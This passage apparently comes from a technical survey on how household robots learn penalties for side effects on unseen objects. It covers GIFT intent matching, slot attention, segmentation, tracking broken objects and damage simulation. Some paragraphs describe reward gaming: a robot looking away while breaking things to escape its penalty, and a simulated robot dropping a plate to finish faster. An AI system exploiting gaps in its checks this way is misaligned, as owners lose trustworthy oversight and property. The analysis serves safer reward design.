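GIFT starts with two sets of trajectories from the same scenes. One set shows what the person prefers, and the other comes from a simple controller, such as one that takes the shortest path. The language model receives numbers instead of images. In one example from the prompt, the numbers give the proximity of a banana to a scalpel at each time step, which rises from 0.11 to 0.85 on the controller's path and falls from 0.45 to 0.14 on the preferred one. The sample answer is that the person prefers to keep edible objects at a safe distance from sharp tools.

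Comparing the two paths helps rule out irrelevant explanations. If both paths end at the same shelf, the shelf can't be the reason the person prefers one of them. GIFT takes this step from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024). In that method, a language model compares the demonstration with the path the robot would currently choose. It then names a feature missing from the robot's reward and writes code to calculate it. Inverse reinforcement learning sets the feature's weight, and the process repeats until the robot's path is close enough to the demonstrated one.

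In one of the earlier paper's tests, a simulated arm was supposed to avoid carrying a coffee cup over a laptop. When the cup had new destinations, the arm's paths scored 0.90 on average, where 0 is the worst possible path and 1 the best. The task is close to penalizing a side effect, but the laptop had appeared in training.

To find a more general explanation than a single feature, GIFT prompts the model for three possible intents, in order of likelihood. Each intent must refer to categories of objects instead of particular ones. A second prompt has the model turn the categories into short questions, such as "is this a fruit?"

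### Translating the new scene

The third request contains the intents, the questions, the list of training objects and the list of new objects. The language model has to map each new object to the training object with the same role, or label it "distractor" if it is irrelevant to the intent. Several new objects may map to the same training object.

Amin and colleagues write K(s, s′ | ω) for the similarity between a training state s and a new state s′, given the intent ω. It ranges from 0 to 1. The alignment f picks the training state that is most similar to the new one:

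f_ω(s′) = argmax over s in S_train of K(s, s′ | ω)

where S_train is the set of training states. To score a new trajectory ξ′, the robot aligns each of its states and applies the old reward R to the result:

R̃(ξ′ | ω) = R(f_ω(ξ′))

In practice, the alignment changes only what each object counts as and leaves its position the same. The similarity K is either 1 or 0, although the method would also allow values in between.

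Suppose a robot has learned a penalty of 10 × proximity(mug, laptop) at every step. In a new kitchen it carries a soup ladle past a game console and a rubber duck. If the intent is to keep liquids away from electronics, the ladle should map to the mug, the console to the laptop and the duck to "distractor". When the ladle's proximity to the console is 0.8, the robot receives a penalty of 10 × 0.8 = 8, although neither object appeared in training. The edge costs in the previous section could also cover this case, but only if the scene description marked the ladle as holding liquid and the console as electronic. Here the language model infers these properties from the objects' names.

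### A bound on the error

Replacing objects with others could distort the reward. The paper's appendix gives a limit on the distortion, which rests on a smoothness assumption. For any two states, the learned reward may differ by at most a constant L times their dissimilarity:

|R(s) − R(s′)| ≤ L × (1 − K(s, s′ | ω))

Adding this up over the steps t of a trajectory gives

|R̃(ξ′ | ω) − R(ξ′)| ≤ L × Σ_t (1 − K(f_ω(s′_t), s′_t | ω))

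For example, if L is 10 and each of 20 steps has a similarity of 0.95, the error is at most 10 × 20 × 0.05 = 10. With the researchers' yes-or-no similarity, the maximum error is 0 if every step matches and 200 if none does.

The bound limits the difference between the aligned reward and R(ξ′), the old reward applied directly to the new scene. GIFT exists because that old reward may be arbitrary for unseen objects, so a small difference doesn't show that either reward is close to what the person wants. The smoothness assumption can also be false. If the language model wrongly gives a toothbrush and a paintbrush a similarity of 1, the assumption holds only if the reward treats them identically, and nothing in the training ensures that it does.

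### Looks, names and purposes

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT with a simulated robot arm on four tabletop tasks with over 50 unseen objects.

| Task | Intent | Margin over the next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Place Mug | Keep liquids away from water-sensitive objects | 7% |
| Sweep Spill | Sweep paper items away from a spill | 7% |
| Pack Backpack | Pack art supplies, or reading material | 20% |
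| Store Into Drawer | Store valuables, or electronics | 20% |

The researchers compared GIFT with three other ways of matching objects. One compared generated images of the objects, another compared written descriptions, and the third used the same language model as GIFT (GPT-4o, now an old model) but left out the inferred intent. Each method had to predict which of two trajectories a person would prefer. A correct prediction counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5, averaged over 250 pairs per scene and three random seeds. The preferences came from a reward function the researchers had defined, so they could check every prediction.

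The errors in Pack Backpack show why similarity in looks or wording is a poor guide. The robot had learned to pack paintbrushes, but the intent was to pack art supplies in general. A toothbrush has a similar name to a paintbrush and a broomstick has a similar shape, and both measures placed these objects close to it. Both also rated molding clay and a tablet with a stylus, which are art supplies, as dissimilar. Changing the threshold for a match can't solve this, because any threshold low enough to include the clay also includes the toothbrush. Even with the threshold that worked best on the test objects, the baselines using these measures made many errors on the confusing ones.

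When the language model wasn't given the person's intent, it often ruled out relevant objects. A metal paintbrush, a wooden pencil and a screwdriver could be grouped as art supplies or by material, and the list doesn't show which grouping the person had in mind.

Amin and colleagues recreated two tasks on a physical arm, using intents that the language model inferred from demonstrations on that arm. In each task, they used the reward to choose among four trajectories, each moving a different new object. The table shows which object each method favored.

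| Basis for matching | Packed as an art supply | Stored as a valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (GIFT) | Molding clay | iPhone |
| Images | Dish scrubber | Paper ring |
| Written descriptions | Toothbrush | Digital clock |
| Language model without the intent | Salt shaker | Hand sanitizer |

When the intent changed to packing reading material, GIFT chose a notebook and ignored the art supply. When it changed to storing electronics, GIFT chose a headset over a valuable bracelet.

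These trials tested task rewards, but Place Mug comes closest to testing a side-effect penalty, because the robot must deliver the mug and the intent concerns what to avoid on the way. GIFT's margin there was one of the two smallest, perhaps only because the task, which the researchers rank as the simplest of the four, left less room for improvement. The result is still some of the most direct evidence that a learned penalty can carry over to unseen objects.

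Place Mug was also a ranking test, run only in simulation. The reward, like the spatial relations that Bobu and colleagues tested, may be less reliable when a robot searches for high-scoring trajectories.

### Avoiding a laptop after a demonstration with a drill

Language models had helped robots generalize from a few examples before GIFT. *TidyBot* (2023) used one to summarize a person's choices about where household objects belong, and then to decide where to put new ones. It chose the right place for 91.2 percent of unseen objects in the paper's benchmark. A mistake in tidying usually means that an object ends up on the wrong shelf.

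A related approach, language-guided abstraction, removes irrelevant objects from the robot's view. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave a language model an instruction and a list of possible objects and colors, and asked which ones mattered. Software then blanked out the rest of the image, and the robot learned to imitate demonstrations from what remained. In one task, an arm had to sweep a block without touching a pan. The resulting policies performed better than those trained by ordinary imitation when the relevant objects changed color or an irrelevant object appeared.

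But people rarely mention everything they care about. If an instruction only asks the robot to throw away a can, the language model may blank out a laptop on the floor. Peng, Bobu and colleagues addressed this in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) by looking for pairs of scenes in which the person behaved differently for no reason given in the instruction. A language model listed preferences that could explain the difference and gave each one a probability. In nine simulated scenarios, the method tended to do better than abstraction based on the instruction alone, and the improvement was statistically significant in four.

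The researchers also tested the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. In the demonstrations, a person steered Spot straight ahead when a shirt lay on the floor, but steered it around a drill. In new scenes, Spot walked across a pair of pants and around a laptop. The demonstrations included no laptops, so the avoidance carried over to a new kind of object. Most failures came from captions that described an object badly.

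This is encouraging, although Spot had learned by imitation and had no penalty function. The test also doesn't show which preference transferred. "Avoid electronics" and "avoid hard objects" both explain Spot's behavior, since the shirt and the pants are soft. A block of wood in Spot's path would have distinguished the two.

### Intents that are too broad or too narrow

The same ambiguity affects GIFT. Suppose the demonstrations show a person keeping a full coffee cup away from a laptop. Each of the following intents fits these demonstrations.

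| Intent | Soup near a game console | Coffee near a passport | Dry sponge near a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid laptops | No penalty | No penalty | Penalty |
| Keep liquids away from electronics | Penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| Keep liquids away from water-sensitive objects | Penalty | Penalty | No penalty |
| Keep everything away from valuable objects | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |

"Avoid laptops," the misreading described in the first section, is too narrow because it leaves out the console, and too broad because it needlessly keeps the sponge away from the laptop. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that language models vary unpredictably in how general an intent they infer. Their prompt discourages both generic answers, such as "the human prefers to avoid objects," and answers that name particular objects, but it leaves a wide range in between. The paper gives two versions of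 the mug intent, one about water-sensitive electronics and one about water-sensitive objects, and only the second protects a passport.

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) reports that when language models form general hypotheses, they sometimes repeat an observation as if it were an explanation, and sometimes reason in the wrong direction through a hierarchy of concepts. A model making the first error would treat "keep the cup away from the laptop" as the whole intent, which is too narrow to help with a new object.

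Even a correct intent may not fix the reward it is used with. Suppose the arm always held a full mug in training, and the learned penalty depends only on how close the gripper is to the laptop, not on what the gripper holds. Relabeling a sponge as a distractor then changes nothing. The robot will keep avoiding the laptop unless the language model also labels the laptop a distractor whenever the robot carries something dry.

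One safeguard is for the robot to ask the person. In the method Peng and colleagues tested on Spot, the robot asks when the language model's probabilities are spread too evenly across explanations. For example, it accepts an explanation with a probability of 90 percent when two others have 5 percent each, but asks when four explanations have 25 percent each. In a study with 12 people, robots that asked learned personal preferences better than robots that relied on the model's best guess. However, the robot won't ask if the model gives a high probability to a wrong explanation. GIFT doesn't yet estimate its confidence in an intent or ask when that confidence is low.

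Another safeguard is to test a general concept before using it. In *SCALE* (2026), a language model proposed a hazard concept with three properties: a rigid fragment, a sharp edge and likely contact. The shards of a broken vase would fit this description. The system used the concept only after it passed an independent validation test. The full system was slightly less accurate on routine cases than a method that extracts rules directly from data (89.22 percent compared with 91.11 percent), but general concepts helped on difficult cases.

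### Objects that the language model dismisses

A matching error can have very different consequences for a task and for a penalty. If GIFT wrongly treats the molding clay as irrelevant during packing, the clay stays on the table, and the person notices that it is missing from the bag. If GIFT wrongly treats the game console as irrelevant, the robot can carry soup over it.

The dismissed console adds no penalty because the paper's prompts define proximity as 0 when two objects are far apart or when one of them is missing from the scene. Once the console counts as a distractor, the translated scene contains no laptop, so proximity(mug, laptop) is 0 and the penalty of 8 from the earlier example disappears. The same would happen if the detector had missed the console.

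GIFT makes this kind of error more likely because its prompt has the model label an object a distractor when it can't find a strong match. This default is sensible for packing a bag, since most objects in a room don't belong in the bag, but it is risky for a penalty. A whitelist, by contrast, protects an object that nobody has considered from every unlisted change. A later section discusses how cautious a robot should be with objects that fit no known kind.

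Amin and colleagues ran the matching step ten times and kept the most common result, which also discards uncertainty. If the console is matched to the laptop in four runs and dismissed in six, the robot gets no penalty. Weighting the penalty by the share of runs would give 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. This might still be too low to stop the robot, but it would at least favor a route around the console when the detour is small.

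A gentler way to handle irrelevant information comes from Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*. Their robot hands a mug to a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks each number as relevant (m_j = 1) or irrelevant (m_j = 0). The obvious next step would be to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but a wrong mark would then remove useful information completely. Instead, the training procedure changes each irrelevant number at random and adds a cost if the learned reward r changes too:

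Σ_j (1 − m_j) × |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

The robot balances this penalty against how well the reward explains the demonstrations, so demonstrations that clearly show that a number matters can outweigh a wrong mark. In the researchers' tests, the full method needed up to 4.7 times less data than earlier methods that learn rewards from language and demonstrations.

This corrects wrong marks only for objects that appear in the demonstrations. An unseen console has no demonstrations to outweigh the language model's mistake. The robot would need other evidence, such as an answer from its owner.

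### The same cup, full and empty

GIFT's experiments gave the language model clean, symbolic descriptions of the objects and scenes. Amin and colleagues note that real descriptions may be noisy and cause failures they did not explore. An accurate description can also omit what matters. If it contains only the word "cup", both a full cup and an empty one will map to the full mug from training, and the robot will carry the empty cup as carefully as if it could spill.

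*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) also argues that recognizing objects is not enough for household robots. It cites 30 trials of CORE, a safety system for a four-legged robot. The remaining failures came from misinterpreting the situation or putting a safety boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a way to learn how an object's condition changes the importance of avoiding it. The method starts with a base feature φ, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop, scaled from 0 to 1. A neural network then uses φ and the rest of the state to compute a calibrated feature φ′.

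Suppose the network learns φ′ = 1 − fullness × (1 − φ), and the penalty is 10 × (1 − φ′). The cup is close to the laptop, with φ = 0.2.

| Cup | Calibrated feature φ′ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.2 | 8 |
| Half full | 0.6 | 4 |
| Empty | 1.0 | 0 |

The owner's dislike of spills is the same in all three rows, and only the importance of the distance changes. Keeping the two separate lets the robot reuse the calibrated feature in a new task, where the owner may weigh spills against speed differently.

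To teach the feature, a person compares two situations and picks the one that does better on it. For laptop distance, they might choose an empty mug near the laptop over a full one near it. They can also call the two equal, which teaches the robot, for example, that distance to a stove doesn't matter when the stove is off. Simulations with blocks, cups and utensils compared the method with the best alternative after both had received the same number of answers in training. When the robot could ask only five to ten further questions about overall preferences, the method was up to 15 percent more accurate. It needed about a tenth as many of these questions to reach the same accuracy.

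The simulated robots sometimes failed to learn that a feature didn't matter in certain situations, such as when a cup was empty or a stove was off. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to choosing questions at random, which left out important situations. A robot with this fault would be overcautious and keep avoiding the laptop even when carrying an empty cup. The tests also gave the robots the cup's fullness as a number, so they don't show whether a robot could judge the fullness of an unfamiliar ladle.

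The researchers then asked 12 people to teach a robot how an object's condition should affect its distance from a person and from a stove. The participants gave higher ratings for how well the robot had learned their preferences after 50 answers than after 25, with little further improvement after 100. For distance from a person, six participants wanted roughly the same behavior, and the other six described five variations on it. For distance from a stove, seven agreed and each of the other five wanted something different. A language model that infers the most common preference would have been right for only about half of these people.

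## When learned object representations divide the scene wrongly

The methods described so far start from a list of objects, and most of their tests supplied an error-free list. A household robot has to produce this list from camera images. One option is to train a neural network to divide images into objects without human labels. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to do this that many later systems build on.

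### How slot attention works

An image network first converts the picture into a grid of feature vectors, each describing a small patch and its position. The designer chooses a number of slots, and the program fills each slot with random numbers from the same distribution. The slots then compete for the patches. For patch i and slot j, the program calculates a matching score M_ij and converts the scores into shares:

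a_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il)

This formula is a softmax over the slots l, so the shares of each patch add up to 1, and a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. If a patch has a score of 2 with one slot and 0 with each of two others, the shares are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

Each slot then averages the features of all the patches, weighted by its share of each patch, and a small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's old contents. The program runs three rounds of competition and updating. After the first round, a slot may still mix parts of several objects, but by the second, most slots represent only one.

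A decoder draws a separate picture from each slot, and a mask that marks which pixels the slot accounts for. The program blends the pictures into one image, and training the network reduces the mean squared difference between this image and the original.

Because the slots share one format and have no fixed order, a designer can apply the shared cost function c to each slot and sum the results. The number of slots can also change after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a network with seven slots on images of at most six objects, and it still worked well with eleven slots on images of up to ten.

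On three sets of simple computer-generated images, the network's divisions scored 98.8, 91.3 and 99.5 percent for agreement with the true objects. The last figure leaves out one of five training runs, in which the network cut the images into stripes.

The researchers could easily spot that run because its reconstructions were poor. Other bad divisions barely affect the reconstruction, because training rewards accurate pixels and nothing in it favors the divisions people care about. Suppose a glass ornament covers 100 of the 16,384 pixels in a 128-by-128 image. If the network gives those pixels the color of the table and is off by 0.2 at each one, the total squared error rises by 100 × 0.04 = 4. An error of only 0.02 at each of the other pixels adds 16,284 × 0.0004 = 6.5. The network can therefore reduce its total error more by matching the rest of the image slightly better than by representing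 the ornament.

People don't always agree on the right division. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) gives the example of a tree, which can be one object or a collection of branches and leaves. Someone who would mind losing a single chess piece needs the robot to see 32 pieces rather than one chess set.

### What each error does to the penalty

Suppose a robot sweeps two vases off a table and both break, and the penalty should be 10 for each vase. The table below shows what a shared cost function might return for different divisions of the scene.

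| Division of the scene | What the cost function receives | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Two broken vases | 20 |
| Both vases in one slot | One broken vase | 10 |
| Each vase split over three slots | Six broken parts | 60 if each part resembles a vase, 0 if none does |
| Both vases absorbed into the table | A slightly altered table | 0 |

Merging can do more harm when the robot breaks only one of the two vases. The slot then represents something half intact and half shattered, and c's training data included nothing like that.

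Learned object representations are especially likely to get small objects wrong. *Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different methods could tell whether pairs of patches from photographs belonged to the same object. On small objects, three slot-based methods were right 62 to 75 percent of the time. A simple classifier using only the features of a pretrained image network, without slots, was right 79 percent of the time.

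A model with too few slots has to merge objects. If it has seven slots and uses one for the background, only six are left for a shelf of twelve objects, so at least one slot must hold two or more. When Dey and colleagues gave one method 144 slots instead of seven, a classifier using the slots correctly identified the category of 69 percent of objects, up from 49 percent. But extra slots also make it easier to split one object across several slots.

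Researchers have measures for both errors. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026), for example, reports the average number of real objects each slot captures, where 1.0 is ideal. Such an average gives every object the same weight, so merging two cushions counts as much as merging a vase with the table under it.

Slots can also swap their contents between frames. Slot attention starts from random numbers, so slot 1 may hold the vase in one frame and a mug in the next. A whitelist assumes that each slot keeps the same object, so it would register two unlisted changes, vase → mug and mug → vase. With a penalty of 10 for each, the robot would lose 20 although neither object had changed.

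A program can avoid this by pairing each slot with the most similar slot in the next frame. This works well for intact objects, but a vase looks different after it breaks. If someone carries in a new vase just as the old one breaks, the program may pair the old vase with the new one, and the robot gets no penalty.

### One object with an unfamiliar look

A vase never seen in training may cause the network to divide the scene wrongly, even when the rest of the room is familiar. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues tested this in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2022), using slot attention and three other methods current at the time. They trained each method ten times on each of five sets of synthetic images: simple 3D solids, flat overlapping shapes, furnished rooms, stacks of blocks and Tetris-like pieces.

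They then altered one object per image. Some objects got a random new color, and others got the texture of Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. In the images of flat shapes, they added a triangle, a shape that had not appeared in training.

The networks usually still found the altered object. A new color or shape typically didn't affect how well they divided the scene, although slot attention did worse on the Tetris-like pieces. A new texture made the divisions moderately worse in some cases.

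Describing the object was harder. Dittadi and colleagues trained small predictors to read properties such as shape, size and position from each slot. Predictions for the altered object were often much worse than before, while those for its neighbors hardly changed. The predictors were not tested on the new color or shape, so these errors were in properties that the researchers had not altered. An unfamiliar glaze on a vase could similarly distort the shape information in its slot, and a cost function that recognizes vases by shape would then fail.

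Retraining the predictors on images with altered objects did not help much, which suggests that the slots had lost the information. If so, an owner can't fully correct the problem by penalizing the robot for breaking the new vase, because c would still receive a poor description of the vase. A full correction would require changing the networks that produce the slots.

### Segmentation models in place of slots

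Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that segmentation models have largely solved the problem of dividing images into objects. These models learn from example masks, which mark each object's pixels, instead of from reconstructing images, so their training favors particular divisions.

The researchers compared two of these models, SAM and HQES, with slot-based methods on synthetic scenes of 11 to 23 realistic objects. On a 100-point measure of how closely the masks fit the objects, SAM scored 69.7, HQES 63.8, and the best slot-based method 29.9.

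Masks can also weaken shortcuts. If a program cuts out each object and describes it separately, the hall table no longer appears in the description of the vase. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on photographs with misleading backgrounds. On one set, a classifier's accuracy rose from 91.9 to 95.2 percent when they used the true label to help choose the right mask. When a program chose the mask without the label, accuracy was 88.6 percent, lower than with no mask.

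A penalty that sums over all objects avoids this choice because it applies to every mask. However, these include masks of shadows, reflections and the pattern on the vase, each of which can add a small error to the sum.

In *SegDAC*, Brown and Berseth (2025) used segmentation to train robots in simulation. A detector draws boxes around objects that match a short list of words, such as "cube" or "bowl", and a fast version of SAM outlines what is in each box. The program averages the image features inside each outline into one vector. The robot's policy can take any number of these vectors.

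The researchers trained on eight tasks with normal visuals, then changed the colors, textures, lighting and camera. In the hardest setting, where a cube might have the same pattern as the target, SegDAC's average score fell from 0.41 to 0.30. The average score of a pixel-based method designed to ignore distractions fell from 0.37 to 0.15. These scores measure task reward, not a side-effect penalty.

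The segmentation in these tests was unstable. In one task, the number of segments varied between 5 and 21, and sometimes the object the robot was supposed to move disappeared from the input partway through. The robot could often continue anyway. Brown and Berseth suggest that this is because each vector also contains some information about the rest of the scene.

This robustness may not extend to penalties. The simulator calculated SegDAC's task reward from the true state of the world, so a missing segment affected only what the robot perceived. If the robot calculates its own penalty from the segments, a missing vase segment also removes the penalty for breaking the vase. And if each vector contains information about the surroundings, the hall table is again part of the vase's description, so the learned penalty could still depend on the table.

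### A perfect mask leaves the kind open

SAM and HQES outline objects without naming them, so even a mask that follows the edge of the squat clay vase exactly doesn't show whether the object is a vase or a flowerpot. In SegDAC, the detector's labels can be wrong without affecting the outlines, because SAM uses only the position of each box. This helps a policy that ignores the labels, but a penalty attached to the class "vase" depends on them.

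Dey and colleagues separated the two abilities by keeping the masks fixed and changing only how the objects were described. With seven masks per image from a method called FT-DINO, a classifier named the right category for 49.1 percent of objects when given the slots, and for 61.2 percent when given a plain average of the pretrained features inside the same masks. With 144 masks, the figures were 68.9 and 77.7 percent. The slots had therefore lost information that the original features contained.

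More accurate masks did not by themselves improve the naming. FT-DINO divides images much more accurately than an earlier method, DINOSAUR, but with averaged features and seven masks, DINOSAUR's masks led to slightly more correct categories (62.8 percent). FT-DINO's masks did help language models answer questions about the images.

For a penalty on breaking vases, the averaged features are the better choice. But even at 77.7 percent accuracy, the classifier got more than one object in five wrong, and it had been trained on these categories of object.

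### When one vase becomes many shards

The whitelist example assumed that the robot still treats the pieces as the same object that was a vase. Trackers, the programs that follow objects from frame to frame, often fail to do this. A tracker may keep the label "vase" on the largest piece, so that nothing seems to have changed. Or it may lose track of the vase and register the shards as new objects. The vase then has no description after the breakage and the shards have none before it, so no pair (o_i, o_i′) links the vase to the shards. Unless the designer adds a rule for such cases, the penalty is zero.

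*Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that losing the object is the more common error. The paper tested SAM 2.1, a version of SAM for video, on recordings of people cutting, opening or otherwise changing objects. Over 70 percent of the pixels SAM 2.1 marked belonged to the object or its parts, but it marked less than 55 percent of all the pixels that belonged to them.

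The tracking system TubeletGraph starts a new track wherever an object appears that no existing track covers. It links the new track to an old object if the two overlap and look similar enough. For example, when a person pulls a sheet of foil from a box, the system should link the foil to the box but not to the person's hands. TubeletGraph found only 20.4 percent of the annotated changes at the right time.

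TubeletGraph looks for a change only after the tracker has lost part of an object, so it can perform worse with a better tracker. *Taking Apart and Putting Together* (Gardenal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed this on videos of people taking objects apart. Replacing SAM 2.1 with the newer SAM 3 reduced TubeletGraph's recall (the share of real splits it found) from 22.7 to 3.5 percent.

Gardenal and colleagues' system, TIPO, checks every frame for splits instead. A partly hidden object, such as a pen behind someone's fingers, can also appear as two pieces, so TIPO has to distinguish these cases from real splits. It picks a point on each piece and uses a segmentation model to outline the object there. It then scores each possible grouping of the pieces into objects. For each proposed object, fit is the share of the object that the outlines cover, and leak is the share of the other pieces that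 they cover. The grouping's score is the product of fit × (1 − leak) over all its proposed objects.

In an ideal case with two pieces of equal size, the scores are as follows.

| Proposed grouping | Pen behind fingers | Pen snapped in half |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two objects | 0 | 1 |

When fingers cover part of an intact pen, a point on either visible piece produces an outline of the whole pen. If TIPO proposes that the pieces are two objects, each outline extends completely into the other piece, and the score is 0. If the pen has snapped, each outline covers only its own half, so treating the halves as one object gives a fit of 0.5, while treating them as two gives a perfect score. A vision-language model checks the winning proposal before TIPO accepts it.

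With SAM 3, TIPO detected 48.4 percent of splits, and 60.4 percent of the splits it reported were correct. If a robot received its penalty of 10 only when such a system linked the shards to the vase, the average penalty at that detection rate would be 4.8. A larger penalty would also punish the robot more for false alarms, and the robot could still learn to break things in ways that the tracker misses.

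The videos show people handling toys, furniture and things like coffee pots, which come apart into a few recognizable pieces. A shattering vase is probably harder to divide into objects correctly.

TIPO also needs someone to mark the objects of interest in the first frame, but an owner can't know in advance what the robot will break. Lam, Sun and Hariharan (2026), in *Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition*, remove this requirement with ATLAS, a system that tracks everything in a video both forward and backward. When a new object appears, ATLAS traces its region backward. If the region merges into an object that was already there, as a shard's would into a vase, ATLAS treats the new object as a possible fragment. Otherwise, the object has probably just entered the view.

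ATLAS correctly identified 37.3 percent of splits, including their timing, the objects involved and a description of what happened. ATLAS needs the whole recording, so a robot could use it to calculate penalties after a run but not during one.

SAM 2 often keeps a single mask over separating pieces for several frames, so ATLAS tends to register a split late. A cost function that compares the scene just before and just after each action could then penalize the wrong action. ATLAS uses a vision-language model to correct the timing. Without this correction, its recall for splits and assemblies combined fell from 36.1 to 25.2 percent.

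Lam and colleagues also asked a language model, GPT-4.1, to find the changes directly from video frames, and used SAM 3 to locate the objects it named. This combination timed 65.2 percent of the changes correctly, more than ATLAS did, but it located all the objects involved for only 15.6 percent of the changes. That timing accuracy might be enough for a flat penalty on breaking anything, but a penalty that depends on the kind of object also requires identifying what broke.

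### Objects that leave the view

A designer could avoid linking shards to vases by counting intact vases before and after each action. If the count drops from four to three, the robot receives a penalty of 10. This rule works even if the robot can't recognize shards, but it also penalizes the robot for turning its head away from the hall table, because the vases there go out of view and the count drops. The robot might then avoid leaving the hall.

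If the cost function assigns no penalty when an object disappears from view, it assigns none when a vase falls behind the sofa. The robot would then have an incentive to look away while knocking something over.

Memory helps with part of this. A robot that remembers objects outside its view, as the SafeMem system does, could assume that an unseen vase is still intact and apply the penalty only when it looks at the table again and finds the vase missing. But then it could avoid the penalty by never looking back. A camera that the robot doesn't control, such as one fixed to the wall of the hall, would remove this incentive for the vases the camera can see.

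Partly hidden objects cause a milder version of the problem. When Dittadi and colleagues covered part of each image with a gray square, the networks separated the objects almost as well as before, but predictions of the objects' properties generally became less accurate. A robot may therefore detect an object behind the flowers but fail to recognize it as a vase.

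## When members of a kind differ in fragility or value

A penalty on a kind of object applies equally to all its members, which is appropriate only if they are interchangeable, as Guestrin and colleagues assumed of objects in the same class. A robot can outline an object exactly, recognize it as a vase and still apply the wrong penalty, because some vases are plastic and bounce when they fall. Objects of the same kind can also differ in value. A plain cup may look like every other cup in the kitchen but be the only thing its owner has left from a grandmother.

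A penalty can instead depend on a physical property, such as how easily an object breaks, or on what the object means to its owner.

| Penalty attaches to | Plastic vase | Plain heirloom cup | What the robot has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Too high | Too low | What the object is |
| Physical property | About right | Too low | How easily the object breaks |
| Meaning to the owner | About right | About right | How the owner feels about this particular object |

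Personal meaning produces the best penalties in the table but generalizes worst to new objects. Most ceramic objects are brittle, so a robot that has learned about a few can make a good guess about the next, but learning that one cup was a gift doesn't help it judge another cup.

### A kind's average and each object's deviation

Statisticians often use a two-level model for groups whose members differ. Here it writes the cost of breaking object i, which belongs to kind k, as

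c_i = μ_k + δ_i

where μ_k is the average cost for the kind and δ_i is the amount by which this object differs from the average.

Suppose the owner rated the loss of the three broken vases at 10, 9 and 2. The mean is 7, which is also the best guess for a fourth vase. The deviations from the mean are 3, 2 and −5, and their squares add up to 38, so the standard deviation is √(38/2), or about 4.4. The spread around the guess for the fourth vase is √(19 + 19/3), or about 5. It is slightly larger because three ratings give only a rough estimate of the mean.

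Suppose three known vases have penalties of 10, 9 and 2. A robot that applies their average, 7, to every new vase will break any of them for a shortcut worth 8, although two of the known vases had penalties above 8. If the vases rated 10 and 9 were ceramic and the one rated 2 was plastic, averaging each material separately reduces the sum of squared deviations from 38 to 0.5, so material explains about 99 percent of the variation. The predicted penalty is then 9.5 for a new ceramic vase, with a spread of about 0.9, and 2 for a new plastic one, with a spread of about 1. With these predictions, the robot goes around ceramic vases but will break plastic ones to take the shortcut.

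With only three observations, these spreads are less precise than they look. If costs follow a normal distribution, a standard 95 percent prediction interval runs from about −15 to 29 for the fourth vase, and from about −1.5 to 20.5 for a new ceramic vase. The 99 percent figure is also weak evidence, because any attribute that separates the low-cost vase from the other two, such as its color, would explain just as much.

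The model also determines how far one comment about a particular object should move the robot's estimate. If the owner rates a new vase at y, the updated estimate is

μ_k + w × (y − μ_k), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of true costs within the kind and σ² is the variance of the errors in the owner's ratings. Suppose the owner rates an heirloom vase at 20. If τ² is 19 and σ² is 9, w is about 0.68 and the estimate rises from 7 to 15.8. If the robot has only dealt with vases of similar value, so that τ² is 1, w is 0.1 and the estimate rises only to 8.3. The robot then treats most of what the owner said as noise. A designer would do better to let an explicit statement about one object override the average.

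### Damage from force, heat and liquid

A property-based penalty depends on what happens to an object physically. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) added such a penalty to two widely used robot simulators. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses health when force, temperature or contact with liquid exceeds a threshold set for that object. If an object has several parts, its health is that of the most damaged part.

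The mechanical damage at each time step is

d_mech = Λ × max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − E, 0)

F∥ adds up the components of the contact forces along the object's acceleration and is large when the object hits the floor. F⊥ adds up the components at right angles to the acceleration and represents sustained loads, such as squeezing. α and β set how sensitive the object is to F∥ and F⊥, E is the threshold, and Λ sets how quickly damage grows beyond it.

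The table applies the researchers' published settings to a single knock with F∥ = 30 and F⊥ = 20.

| Object | α | β | Threshold E | Λ | Load | Health lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Vase | 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Plate | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Coffee cup | 1 | 0.5 | 150 | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| Default | 1 | 1 | 30 | 0.1 | 50 | 2 |

Heat and liquid damage work the same way. A laptop, for example, starts losing health when more than 20 simulated droplets touch it. To train a robot, the researchers subtract a multiple of the total damage from the task reward. OopsieVerse therefore directly tests a side-effect penalty, although people wrote the penalty rather than having the robot learn it.

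In one task, a simulated robot had to place a plate on a counter. When trained with the task reward alone, it learned to drop the plate, because that was the quickest way to get the plate closer to the target. Adding the damage penalty raised the share of safe placements from almost 0 to over 80 percent.

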